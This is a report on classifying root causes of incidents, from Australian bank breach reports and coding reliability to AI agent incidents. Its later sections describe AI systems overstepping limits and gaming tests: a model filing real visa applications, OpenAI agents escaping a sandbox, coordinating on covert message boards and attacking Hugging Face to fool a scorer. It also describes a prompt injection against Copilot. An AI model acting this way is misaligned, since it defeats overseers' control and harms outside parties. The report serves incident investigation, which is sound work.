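The rule on grouping may discourage further investigation. Breaches grouped in one report must have the same root cause, and ASIC accepts staff negligence or human error as that shared cause, provided the firm satisfies itself that there is no broader failure. This is a generous reading of "same", since one officer may mistype a figure because the screen is confusing and another because they are tired. A bank that investigates further and separates the two mistakes may have to file a second report, which gives it a small incentive to stop at human error.

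ASIC has not published a figure that would show whether the guidance worked. In October 2024 it found that staff error was still the sole cause in "a significant proportion" of reports on repeated or grouped breaches, but it gave no percentage to compare with the original 55 per cent. It again told firms to check for broader failures. According to Money Management, a later ASIC review still urged firms to analyse root causes so that managers could detect emerging problems.

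### Why firms choose this answer

Haste to meet ASIC's 30-day deadline may explain some first answers of "human error", particularly those that nobody revisits, but it can't be the main reason firms give that answer. In 2023–24, firms finished, or expected to finish, about two-thirds of their investigations within 30 days. ASIC's form lets a firm state that it is still investigating the cause, which firms did in around 9 per cent of reports, and a firm can correct the cause in an update. Banks had far longer to prepare their annual statements under the code, yet they blamed human error more often.

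The design of the form probably matters more. Some categories are so wide that almost anything fits. Among Australia's customer-owned banks, "human error" included staff not following procedures, according to a release carried by Medianet (2023), and nearly every breach involves that. The boundaries between categories can also be odd. Professional Planner's *Breach reporting dashboard leaves misconduct shrouded in mystery* (2025) found two reports of "fraud or forgery" in financial advice on ASIC's dashboard, one of which listed staff negligence or error as the cause. An employee's carelessness may have let a fraudster through, but the entry doesn't show whether it did.

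How a form treats second causes may also affect how often they are reported. Government agencies in New South Wales gave more than one cause for 17 per cent of the data breaches they reported in the second half of 2025, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot* (2026). For banks in 2017–18, the figure was 2.4 per cent. The events differ, so the form may not fully explain the gap. The commission states that its total for human error includes breaches that also had other causes, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

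Firms also have a legal reason to name employee error as the root cause. A company that ticks "system deficiency" may be giving ASIC evidence of a second breach, because licensees must also maintain adequate systems. Reporting an employee's isolated slip admits much less. In June 2026 the Federal Court ordered Mercer Superannuation, a pension fund trustee, to pay A$10.3 million in penalties over its reporting failures. About A$4.1 million of that was for inadequate systems for tracking and reporting investigations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Imposes $10.3 Million Penalty On Mercer Superannuation*.

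But Mercer also admitted in the same case that it had not taken all reasonable steps to ensure that its reports to ASIC weren't materially false or misleading, so a firm that knowingly hides a software fault behind "staff error" could make its position worse. Legal caution is hard to measure, since no firm will admit to it on a form. The banks' figures suggest that it is not decisive, because human error was more common in reports to the code's monitors, who cannot fine anyone, than in reports to ASIC. This comparison is limited, though, because a bank would be reluctant to give its monitor one cause and ASIC another.

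Shallow investigation is the best-supported explanation, and the 55 per cent figure is the strongest evidence for it. Felicity Healy, a litigator quoted by Dew, thought firms had overused the term "human error" because a weakness in the system often leads to the error. Deloitte's survey helps to explain why a bank might not find that weakness. Some staff were reluctant to raise problems because they feared a reprimand or a poor performance score. An employee who expects to be punished has little reason to mention that the whole team skips the expenses check when it is busy, and an investigator who doesn't know this can record only one person's mistake. A finding of staff error also supports the usual remedy, more training, which is cheaper than new software.

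Even so, many of these answers must be right. Nearly half of the reports to ASIC in 2023–24 concerned a single customer. Financial firms deal with customers millions of times a year, and even with a good process, someone will occasionally quote the wrong fee. Spending a month tracing the cause could cost more than the mistake did. At a firm with five employees and no complicated software, an employee's mistake may well be the whole explanation.

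A bank can test the answer "human error" by looking at several errors together. In ASIC's example, a bank had 17 loan files with unverified debts and concluded that each was an isolated mistake. That conclusion is reasonable if the files are spread across branches, officers and types of loan, but if 14 of them came through the same screen, the bank should look at the screen. It could also ask whether another officer with the same training, tools and workload would probably have made the same mistake.

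To avoid requiring a full investigation of every slip, a regulator could accept "staff error" as a complete answer for a first, isolated breach. When a firm reports previous similar breaches or groups several together, the regulator could require either a further cause or the evidence for ruling one out. ASIC's form already collects both facts, so the portal could display the extra question automatically.

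## Whether two people would record the same cause

If compliance officers often record different causes for the same breach, a table of causes partly reflects who filled in the forms. Researchers test for this by having several people categorize the same cases independently and measuring how often their choices match. Most of the evidence comes from aviation and hospitals, with a little from AI.

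### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of cases on which two coders agree is a misleading measure of consistency when one category dominates. Two coders who each picked "human error" at random 93 per cent of the time, as often as banks did in 2017–18, would still agree on about 87 per cent of breaches.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

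A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 reports.

| | Coder B: human error | Coder B: another cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: human error | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Coder A: another cause | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 reports, so observed agreement is 80 per cent. Each picks human error 80 per cent of the time. By chance, both would pick it in 64 per cent of reports (0.8 × 0.8) and both would pick the other cause in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so this falls short of moderate. If each coder had picked each cause half the time and they had still agreed on 80 reports,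 kappa would have been 0.60.

The published total would not show the coders' disagreement, because either coder would attribute 80 per cent of reports to human error. At least one coder recorded a cause other than human error in 30 reports, and both did so in only 10 of those.

Kappa is hard to interpret when a category is very rare. For *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers marked up accounts of aviation incidents. They were unanimous on whether an account contained a contributing factor in 94.8 per cent of 232 cases, but kappa was only 0.06. All three found no such factor in 220 accounts, and only one or two reviewers found one in each of the other 12. Twelve cases are too few for a precise kappa, but because all three reviewers never found a contributing factor in the same account, the 94.8 per cent is no evidence that they could recognise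 one. They were unanimous on human factors less often, in 83.6 per cent of cases, but kappa was 0.77.

### Agreeing on what did not happen

The most heavily tested scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It sorts the causes of accidents into 19 categories on four levels, from the pilot's actions up to the organisation. The US Department of Defense adopted a version in 2005 with 147 detailed codes, such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence".

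O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, had 123 naval aviators, all training as safety officers, use these codes on one of two real accidents. Seven codes were each chosen by at least half of the aviators for one accident, and ten for the other. None of these met the study's strict standard for substantial agreement, which required almost nine in ten to make the same choice. The aviators agreed much more about which codes to leave out. Of the codes that most of them left out, 72 per cent met the standard in one accident and 88 per cent in the other.

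A later test shows that a high overall score can conceal disagreement about individual causes. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, reported a mean kappa of 0.75 among 22 officers, but at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5 per cent of the codes chosen as causes. Real investigators work in teams and see more evidence, so O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, repeated the exercise with 204 students in 30 teams. The equivalent figure was 14.6 per cent.

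ASIC's form could make agreement look misleadingly high in the same way. If two employees each tick one of its 17 root-cause boxes but choose different ones, they still agree on the 15 they both left empty, which is 88 per cent of the list.

People who work with HFACS disagree about what these results mean. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most found acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the review had counted the three military studies as favourable because of their overall scores. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because it considered the military version unreliable. Shappell, who helped develop HFACS, replied that the Air Force should have cut the 147 codes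 and kept the framework.

### Finer categories

Agreement usually falls as categories get finer, which gives Shappell some support on that point. Four studies measured agreement at more than one level of detail.

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), which Shappell co-wrote, tested the original 19 categories on people who had just taken a two-day course. Two hospital studies used PRISMA, a method in which staff trace an incident back to its root causes and then classify them. These were *Feasibility and reliability of PRISMA-Medical for specialty-based incident analysis* (Snijders, van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2009) and *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals* (Smits, Janssen and colleagues, 2009). The fourth study, *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (Goode, Salmon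 and colleagues, 2017), concerned accidents on activities such as kayaking and climbing.

| Study | Coders | Cases | Broadest categories | Finest categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai and colleagues | 125 safety professionals | 95 statements of a cause | 0.79 (4 levels) | 0.67 (19 categories) |
| Snijders and colleagues | Safety committees in nine hospital units | Test cases | 0.70–0.81 | 0.40–0.47 |
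| Smits and colleagues | The original analysts and a second round of analysis | 150 event reports | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Goode and colleagues | 11 outdoor-activity practitioners | Causes from 4 incident reports | 69–74% (14 codes) | 59–64% (107 codes) |

The last row gives plain percentages. The others are kappa or, for the HFACS study, a similar statistic that also corrects for chance.

Hospital staff could distinguish human failures from technical or organisational ones fairly well, but had much more trouble distinguishing between kinds of human failure. The HFACS coders had the same difficulty, with agreement of 0.46 for "decision errors" and 0.56 for "skill-based errors", compared with 0.82 for causes in the physical environment. A regulator that split "staff error" into several kinds of slip would probably get more detailed but less reliable data.

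Broad categories can fail too if they are vague. In *Validating the Danish adaptation of the World Health Organization's International Classification*, Mikkelsen, Thommesen and Andersen (2013) asked 33 hospital safety managers to sort 58 incidents into 29 types, which mostly describe what went wrong and not why. Mean kappa was 0.51. Each manager typically used two or three types for an incident, but the group together used almost nine. For 56 of the 58 incidents, at least one manager chose "resources and organization". Mikkelsen and colleagues suggest precisely defined subtypes for types used this widely, so finer categories may help in some cases.

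### Finding a cause and filing it

The HFACS coders in the table had an easier job than a compliance officer does, because the researchers had already extracted each cause from an accident report and the coders only had to classify it. Agreement tends to be high under those conditions. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two experts labelled statements already extracted from accident reports, and kappa ranged from 0.83 to 0.91.

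When people have to find the causes themselves, they differ more. In the Smits study, the root causes described in two analyses of the same hospital event matched 54 per cent of the time, partly matched 17 per cent and differed 29 per cent. Kappa for the number of root causes was 0.46. *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, an earlier paper by Goode, Salmon and colleagues, reports a test in which 14 risk managers received ten accident reports and a list of 325 specific causes. For one accident, the number of causes a manager selected ranged from seven to 67. The managers also disagreed about whether to classify the misuse of equipment under the equipment or under the person using it, a question that AI incidents will often raise.

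A firm that fills in a root-cause field has to identify the cause and then classify it. Studies that give coders the cause and ask them only to classify it will therefore overstate how consistent firms are likely to be.

Researchers also sometimes measure agreement only on the easier question of what happened. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers reached a kappa of 0.95 on the type of incident and 0.82 on what had gone wrong. A single researcher coded the contributing factors in each report, and the team settled unclear cases at weekly meetings. The meetings may have made the coding more consistent, but they don't measure how consistent it was.

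### Whether training helps

Cohen and colleagues found that reliability was higher in studies that gave coders more training, but the studies also differed in their cases and categories, so training may not explain the difference. The aviators in O'Connor's study had 25 hours of instruction in human factors and aerospace medicine, including two hours of practice with the codes, and still disagreed about causes.

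General expertise seems to help even less. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, found low agreement among both air traffic controllers (36 per cent) and human-factors specialists (35 per cent). In the Danish study, managers with more experience of the previous classification system agreed no more often than the rest.

Practising on real cases and then rewriting the rules looks more promising. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 failures in systems that run AI models. Two people independently sorted about a fifth of the incidents into four root-cause categories, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rulebook. Five engineers then coded the incidents. When the researchers had 31 incidents coded again, kappa was 0.89. The sample was small, there were only four categories, and engineers can often trace an outage in their logs. They may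 find it harder to agree on why a model behaved badly.

### Language models as coders

Researchers rarely test the reliability of public AI incident data. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reported cases, hosts several classification schemes, including one for causes of failure, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Language models could do this cheaply, and researchers have begun to test them on incident reports.

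Agreement depends heavily on the question. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, a model and experts agreed on whether a medication error was involved in 192 of 200 hospital reports. In two of the eight disagreements, the model followed its written rules strictly while the pharmacists considered wider organisational problems. It is harder to judge whether somebody relied too much on an AI system. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), language models and a human coder agreed on this in 78 of 100 AI incidents, with a kappa of 0.53.

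Some high agreement scores call for caution. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify the work tasks involved in 100 AI incidents, then revised the model's instructions and reran it on the same 100. Kappa rose to 0.97, but a fair test would have used incidents that weren't used in the revision.

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compared models' answers with official records of fatal road crashes. It cautions that a mismatch may come from an error in the official record rather than the model's answer.

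The main advantage for a regulator is that one model with one set of instructions could code every firm's description, which would remove differences that arise only because firms' employees understand the categories differently. The regulator could also recode descriptions from earlier years whenever it changed the list of categories. But it should not treat two runs of the same model as two independent coders, because both runs are likely to contain the same mistakes.

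### Agreeing on the wrong cause

High agreement shows that a scheme is reliable, but coders can agree and still be wrong. If a bank's description begins "Due to human error, the officer did not check the customer's expenses", any two coders will probably choose human error, as will a language model. They would agree because the description states a cause clearly, whether or not the bank had investigated properly.

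In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two people sorted 20 AI incidents into six classes and agreed on all of them. One case, an error involving a Waymo self-driving car, was on the border between two classes, and both people classified it by the cause named in the incident description.

To test validity, researchers need a more reliable standard to compare the coders' answers with. O'Connor used the joint verdict of two psychologists who had investigated accidents. The psychologists selected 21 codes for one of the two accidents. The aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on six of those codes and significantly less often than chance on eight. For example, the psychologists thought that routine rule-breaking had contributed to the accident, but only 14 per cent of the aviators did. Two experts can be wrong, but a gap that wide suggests that many aviators overlooked causes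 outside the cockpit.

A regulator could also delete the firm's stated cause from an incident description before anyone else codes it. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*. They gave four language models only the background and overview of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked them to work out the root causes, and experts then assessed the answers. If the remaining facts are not enough to support any cause, the firm probably needs to explain more.

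### What a regulator could do

A regulator could start by having two of its staff independently record a cause for each report in the same sample, without seeing the causes the firm selected. Disagreement between the two would suggest that the categories are unclear or the descriptions lack detail. If they agreed with each other but not with the firm, the firm's choice probably wouldn't match its own description of the incident. The exercise would not show whether that description was true. Checking that would require an audit of the firm's records.

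Estimating kappa precisely takes a fairly large sample. In the worked example, 100 reports give a kappa of 0.38 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.62. With 500 reports, the interval would narrow to about 0.27 to 0.48. ASIC receives enough reports, but a state office that hears from only a few AI developers does not. Such an office could test its categories on published AI incidents before adopting them, much as the Danish researchers tested theirs before finalising them.

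The regulator could then publish agreement for each category, along with how many reports both coders assigned to it and how many only one did. A single overall score would mostly reflect agreement on the most common cause and on the boxes both coders left blank.

When coders can't tell two categories apart, the simplest remedy is to merge them. Smits and colleagues recommended this for causes outside the hospital unit, which produced most of the disagreements between their coders. But merging can discard the distinction a regulator most needs. If coders confused "staff negligence or error" with "inadequate supervision or lack of staff training", combining the two would make the data more reliable but hide whether the firm had trained its staff. It would be better to ask a factual question, such as whether the employee had completed training on that task. Merging makes more sense when the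 regulator would respond to both causes the same way.

All of this depends on keeping the free text, since nobody can recode a cause from a ticked box alone. Longer descriptions also seem to help. In the Danish study, an extra 80 words was associated with a rise of almost ten percentage points in agreement, although the longer reports may have been clearer for other reasons. ASIC could let approved researchers read a sample of its unpublished text in confidence to check the causes on its dashboard. In California and New York, the developer's short statement may be the only text available to code.

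## Recording why an AI system failed

A root-cause list written for banks would work poorly for AI developers because it has no entry for how a model behaves. On ASIC's form, a model that files real visa applications and a server that crashes would probably both count as a "system deficiency".

Anthropic's visa applications show how many places a cause can lie. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, the form failed to load, and the model submitted real ones. An investigator who asked why could find an answer at any of five layers:

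- *Task and instructions.* The model could not complete the task as set, and may have had no instructions for that situation.
- *Environment and permissions.* The model could reach the live State Department website.
- *Tendencies acquired in training.* The model looked for another way to finish when it could have stopped and reported the fault.
- *Monitoring and detection.* Anthropic discovered the applications only in late September, months after the model filed the first of them.
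- *Organisational decisions.* Anthropic deliberately allowed internet access in some tests, so that it could evaluate models on real-world tasks.

All five answers can be true at once, and each suggests a different fix. Anthropic acted on at least two of them. NDTV Profit reports that the company restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes it as saying that it was changing how it trains its models.

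### "Model error" as the new "human error"

"Model error" is an appealing root cause to record for the same reasons that "human error" was so popular with banks. It is nearly always true, because in most AI incidents a model did something it should not have done. It describes the last act before the event, so nobody has to look for earlier causes. It also has a familiar fix. Banks retrain their staff, and a developer can retrain the model or add a line to its instructions.

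An AI developer has more reason to avoid blaming its model than a bank has to avoid blaming one lending officer among thousands of employees, because the model is the developer's main product. The developer may prefer to blame the test. Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures and to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left some test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. OpenAI also named many causes besides the model in its account of the Hugging Face breach.

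The companies wrote those long accounts under heavy public scrutiny. The banks' figures for human error come from short entries about thousands of routine breaches. A developer filling in a form within 72 hours would be in a similar position, and could easily write only "unexpected model behaviour". So the worry about "model error" is reasonable for routine reports, even though the best-known cases don't support it.

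"Misconfiguration" can be just as shallow an answer, since it may explain how an agent got onto the internet but not why the agent then broke into another company.

Investigators can test whether a different AI model would have made the same mistake by giving it the same task, tools and permissions, whereas a bank can only speculate about whether another officer would have made the same error. If models from several developers make the mistake, at least part of the cause is in the task or the environment. If only one model makes it, that model's training is worth examining more closely.

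The Hugging Face breach is a weak version of this test because both models involved came from OpenAI and one did most of the damage. OpenAI reports that some agents that found the others' message board refused to join the attack, so a fault common to every agent can't be the whole explanation.

### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors are the fixed parts of an agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code around the model. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters while working. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain and are failures in how the agent observed, understood, made decisions or carried out actions. Ezell and colleagues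 use these terms to describe observable behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

The four cognitive errors would let an investigator record a more specific cause than "model error". In the visa case, the model may have failed to detect that it had left the practice site. It may have detected the change but failed to infer that the new site would create real applications. Or it may have inferred this and still prioritised finishing the task. Clearer labels on practice sites could help with the first two problems but would do little about the third.

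A regulator should be careful with such fine distinctions. Coders in hospitals and aviation often disagreed about which kind of human failure had occurred, and Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two analysts would choose the same cognitive error for the same incident.

Ezell and colleagues used EchoLeak to show how to code a case without guessing at missing facts. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was that Copilot's software did not filter out the malicious input or block the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email. Ezell and colleagues left the cognitive error open because Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or may have identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The model's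 reasoning traces, the text it generates while working through a task, might show which happened, but they were not public.

The framework largely leaves out the developer's staff. Its full list of factors has no entry for cases where nobody switched on a monitor or passed on a warning. HFACS, the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as an example, has a level for organisational influences. An AI version should have one too, or investigations will tend not to look beyond the model and its surroundings.

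Later official work has focused on evidence and response. The US guidance of October 2026 advises developers who report voluntarily to explain an agent's unsanctioned actions and describe which systems it compromised, according to National Law Review, but none of its ten practices is a scheme for classifying causes. The response framework from Japan's AI Safety Institute adds observability as a criterion, on the grounds that ordinary incident response does not work for decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 recommended common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such formats could include a shared list of causes.

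### The Hugging Face breach at every layer

OpenAI published enough about the breach to fill in all five layers. In the table below, "known" means the company reported it from its own records, and "inferred" means it was concluded from those records.

| Layer | Known | Inferred | Not established publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and instructions | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Seemingly impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating | The exact prompt |
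| Environment and permissions | Agents meant to work alone shared a server for software packages, which had internet access and undiscovered flaws | Stricter isolation would have prevented the breach | Whether other developers' models would also have escaped |
| Training | Probing of systems and unauthorised messages rose during a training run that contributed to the main model | Training rewarded the probing, and training in teamwork spread to unauthorised messages | Whether a model trained differently would have done the same |
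| Monitoring | Monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations | They would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | Whether the July version of the monitors would have done so |
| Organisation | A team saw warning signs in May, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June | An earlier response was possible | Why the May warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |

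The evidence for the task layer shows that trouble was concentrated in unsolved tasks, but it doesn't separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of the time agents spent on it. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. But agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more time to find a message board.

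Causes in the training layer are the least certain. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced attempts to look for hidden files and inspect network settings, and said this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. OpenAI adds in its technical report that it trained the main model during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. Either or both could have taught the model the habit, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

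The technical report gives the sequence of events at the organisational layer but few of the reasons behind it. It does not state who decided to run the evaluations without the monitors, or why. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

Outsiders checked only part of this. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and their work covered 26 June to 13 July. The warning signs in May were out of scope.

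In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what the public would need to know to judge the breach. By the end of August, OpenAI had given at least partial answers about the sandbox, the missing safeguards, the detection of the breach and the earlier warnings. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not published the prompt. The prompt's wording affects how the cause should be coded. If it pressed the agents to succeed at any cost, more of the cause belongs in the task layer and less in training.

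Even the explanation of the agents' aim changed as the investigation went on. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's, described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. According to Forlini, the outside investigators concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own account calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but also says that most agents already had the answer and feared that the scorer would check how they had got it. The scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack.

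The two explanations call for different fixes. Keeping the solutions off the internet would help if the agent is looking for answers, but would make little difference if it already has them and is worried about its grade.

### Running the failure again

A developer that has kept the model and the setup can rerun the same task hundreds of times, changing one thing, to see whether the failure recurs, whereas a bank can't recreate the busy afternoon when an officer made a mistake.

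To investigate a case like the visa applications, a developer could copy the original setup, including a stand-in for the government website, and count the runs in which the agent submits a form outside the practice site.

| Version | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 12 of 200 | 6.0% | 3.5–10.2% |
| Reworded instructions | 11 of 200 | 5.5% | 3.1–9.6% |
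| No live internet access | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.1–2.8% |

If internet access made no difference, a gap as wide as 12 to 1 would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. Access therefore mattered to the outcome, which is unsurprising, since an agent that can't reach a real form can hardly submit one. The one remaining case needs its own investigation, because the agent must have reached a form some other way.

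The result doesn't explain why the agent went looking for a real form. To find out, the developer would also have to count how often the agent tried to get online. If it tried in 13 of the 200 offline runs, the tendency would be about as strong as before, and cutting off access would only have blocked it. The same tendency could then cause a different incident wherever the agent has access to something else.

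With 200 runs of each version, the results in the second row are compatible with the new wording having cut the rate by five percentage points or raised it by four, so they don't prove that instructions have no effect. The developer would need about 750 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 3 per cent. The developer also tried only one new wording, and an explicit instruction to stop if the practice form fails might work much better.

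To study the tendency itself, the developer could test earlier saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. If the rate jumped from 1 to 6 per cent after a stage of training that rewarded finished tasks, the developer would suspect that stage. But a stage of training changes many things at once, so the best way to test whether the reward was responsible would be to repeat the stage without it. This may cost too much for a large model.

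OpenAI ran a test of this kind after the breach. It built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same set of tasks, and found that the rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt from ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the setup matters. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the published result doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing each harness with each prompt, four combinations in all, would separate their effects.

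The causes of a failure can interact. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI thought several changes might have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. If a failure needs three changes together, removing any one of them stops it, so an investigator who tests only one will wrongly conclude that it was the sole cause.

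A failed repair can also test an explanation of why a system failed. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login credential that agents had used to build their first message board on the package server. Within days, the agents had built another by writing messages into folder names. The credential had made the first board easy to build, but agents didn't need it to build one.

Developers can also test a safeguard by replaying the record of an incident through it. The federal guidance recommends this to verify that strengthened controls would have caught the incident. It is more dependable than re-running the agent because the record stays the same each time, but the result depends on which version of the safeguard is tested. OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have raised the alarm a day early concerns the version it was using by late August, after it had improved them with hindsight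 from the investigation. A fair test of the July safeguards would use the July version.

### Where re-runs fail

In its coverage of the NIST workshop, ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. A behaviour that appears in 6 per cent of runs is easy to study, but if it appears once in 100,000 runs, a developer would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. A developer that saw nothing in 200 runs would have learned very little.

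Incidents involving many agents are even harder to reproduce. According to Forlini, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages before and during the Hugging Face attack, and each message could change what other agents did next. An investigator can give one agent a saved copy of the message board and see how it reacts, but can't expect the whole group to repeat the same sequence of actions.

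An incident can be hard to re-run if the original model is gone, or if a customer knows only the product name and not which version was running. OpenAI quarantined the weights of its main model after the breach, which keeps re-runs possible. A re-run also needs a copy of the websites as they were, because websites change and nobody should repeat an attack on live ones.

Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. OpenAI found agents reasoning at length about how the evaluation would grade them. A model that treats a re-run as a test may behave better than it did with a real customer, or worse if it acts as though finishing the task by any means will score points. This is less of a problem for the Hugging Face breach, because the original event was itself a test.

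Reasoning traces can help when re-running the system can't, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer, and that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide it. Anthropic was suitably careful about the false police tip, writing that the model appeared to have "only been producing example content for the task", as quoted by PJ Media. A cause record should mark this explanation as an inference about intent.

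### A usable cause record

A single box for the root cause can't hold all this, so a better form would let the developer enter several contributing factors, each with its own evidence. The table shows two such entries for the hypothetical case.

| Field | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Environment and permissions | Training |
| Factor | Live internet access in a test that did not need it | Agent looks for another way to finish when a task is blocked |
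| Part in the event | Made the submission possible | Led to the attempt |
| Evidence | Re-runs: 12 of 200 with access, 1 of 200 without | Transcripts only |
| Confidence | High | Low |
| Status | Final | Preliminary |
| Finding made by | Safety team that did not run the test | Team that trained the model |
| Free text | One offline run still reached an outside site; cause unknown | Earlier checkpoints saved but not yet tested |

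The confidence level for each factor should depend on the kind of evidence, or it will mostly reflect how cautious the writer is. "High" could require that changing the factor changed the outcome, or that a log shows its effect directly. "Medium" could mean that the factor was present and investigators ruled out the main alternatives. Everything else would be "low", including any explanation based on the model's own account of its reasons.

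For each of the five layers, the developer should have to enter a factor, "examined, none found" or "not examined". The last option matters most because it lets a developer file on time without inventing a cause, and it shows where the search stopped. A regulator could then count the final reports that list a training factor but mark the organisational layer "not examined". That count would directly measure whether "model error" had become the default explanation.

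Developers could fairly object that five layers are too many for a minor event. The full record could be required only for serious or repeated incidents, and a sentence or two could be enough for the rest.

The form needs a status field because early accounts change. On 21 July, OpenAI described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release" and labelled its findings preliminary. The technical report in August called the model an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The first description might lead a reader to recommend better checks before release, while the second points towards controls on research. When an investigation ends, the developer should have to confirm or replace each preliminary entry, and the regulator should keep both versions. Otherwise, as with ASIC's portal, readers won't be able to tell whether an unchanged answer was confirmed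 or someone forgot to update it.

The record should also state who made each finding and whether they had a stake in it. A team that trained a model may know the most about it and have the most reason to blame the test environment. When there are tens of thousands of messages to read, investigators will often use other models to help. The federal guidance recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them, since a closely related model could miss the same things.

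### What developers must keep

Investigators can't establish why a system failed if the evidence is gone. GovAI recommends that reporting rules specify which data developers must preserve, and the federal guidance contains a good starting list: model weights, intermediate checkpoints, the test environment, sandbox and network logs, and any actions or tool calls that the system rejected. Developers should keep these to the extent an investigation needs them. Investigators can use the weights and test environment to re-run the system, and the checkpoints to compare it at different stages of training. Rejected actions show what an agent tried to do but could not, and the investigator in the hypothetical case would use them to count attempts.

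Ezell and colleagues would add the full prompts, change logs for each version of the model, and the versions and state of the tools an agent used. They would put only redacted logs and basic system details in the report itself and have the developer keep the complete records for investigators. A rule should also cover the organisational layer by including the monitors' settings, the alerts they raised and the staff messages about whether to continue, because a developer could preserve every technical record on the federal list and still be unable to show why nobody acted on a warning.

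GovAI also calls for more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to establish which agent took an action and who was running it. Shared credentials make this harder, because a log that records only the credential doesn't identify which of several hundred agents used it. Giving each agent a separate identity would solve much of the problem inside a company. NIST plans work on logging that would cover the origin of records and forensic evidence from AI systems, according to MeriTalk.

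How long to keep data depends on how late incidents are discovered. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic evidently keeps records of its own tests for longer, since it found the false police tip after 72 days. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript would have been deleted six weeks before then. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. Six months would be a sensible minimum for internal tests, where customers' privacy is seldom at stake. A shorter default makes sense for customers' data, with an extension as soon as anyone suspects an incident. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so incidents involving their data may never be explained.

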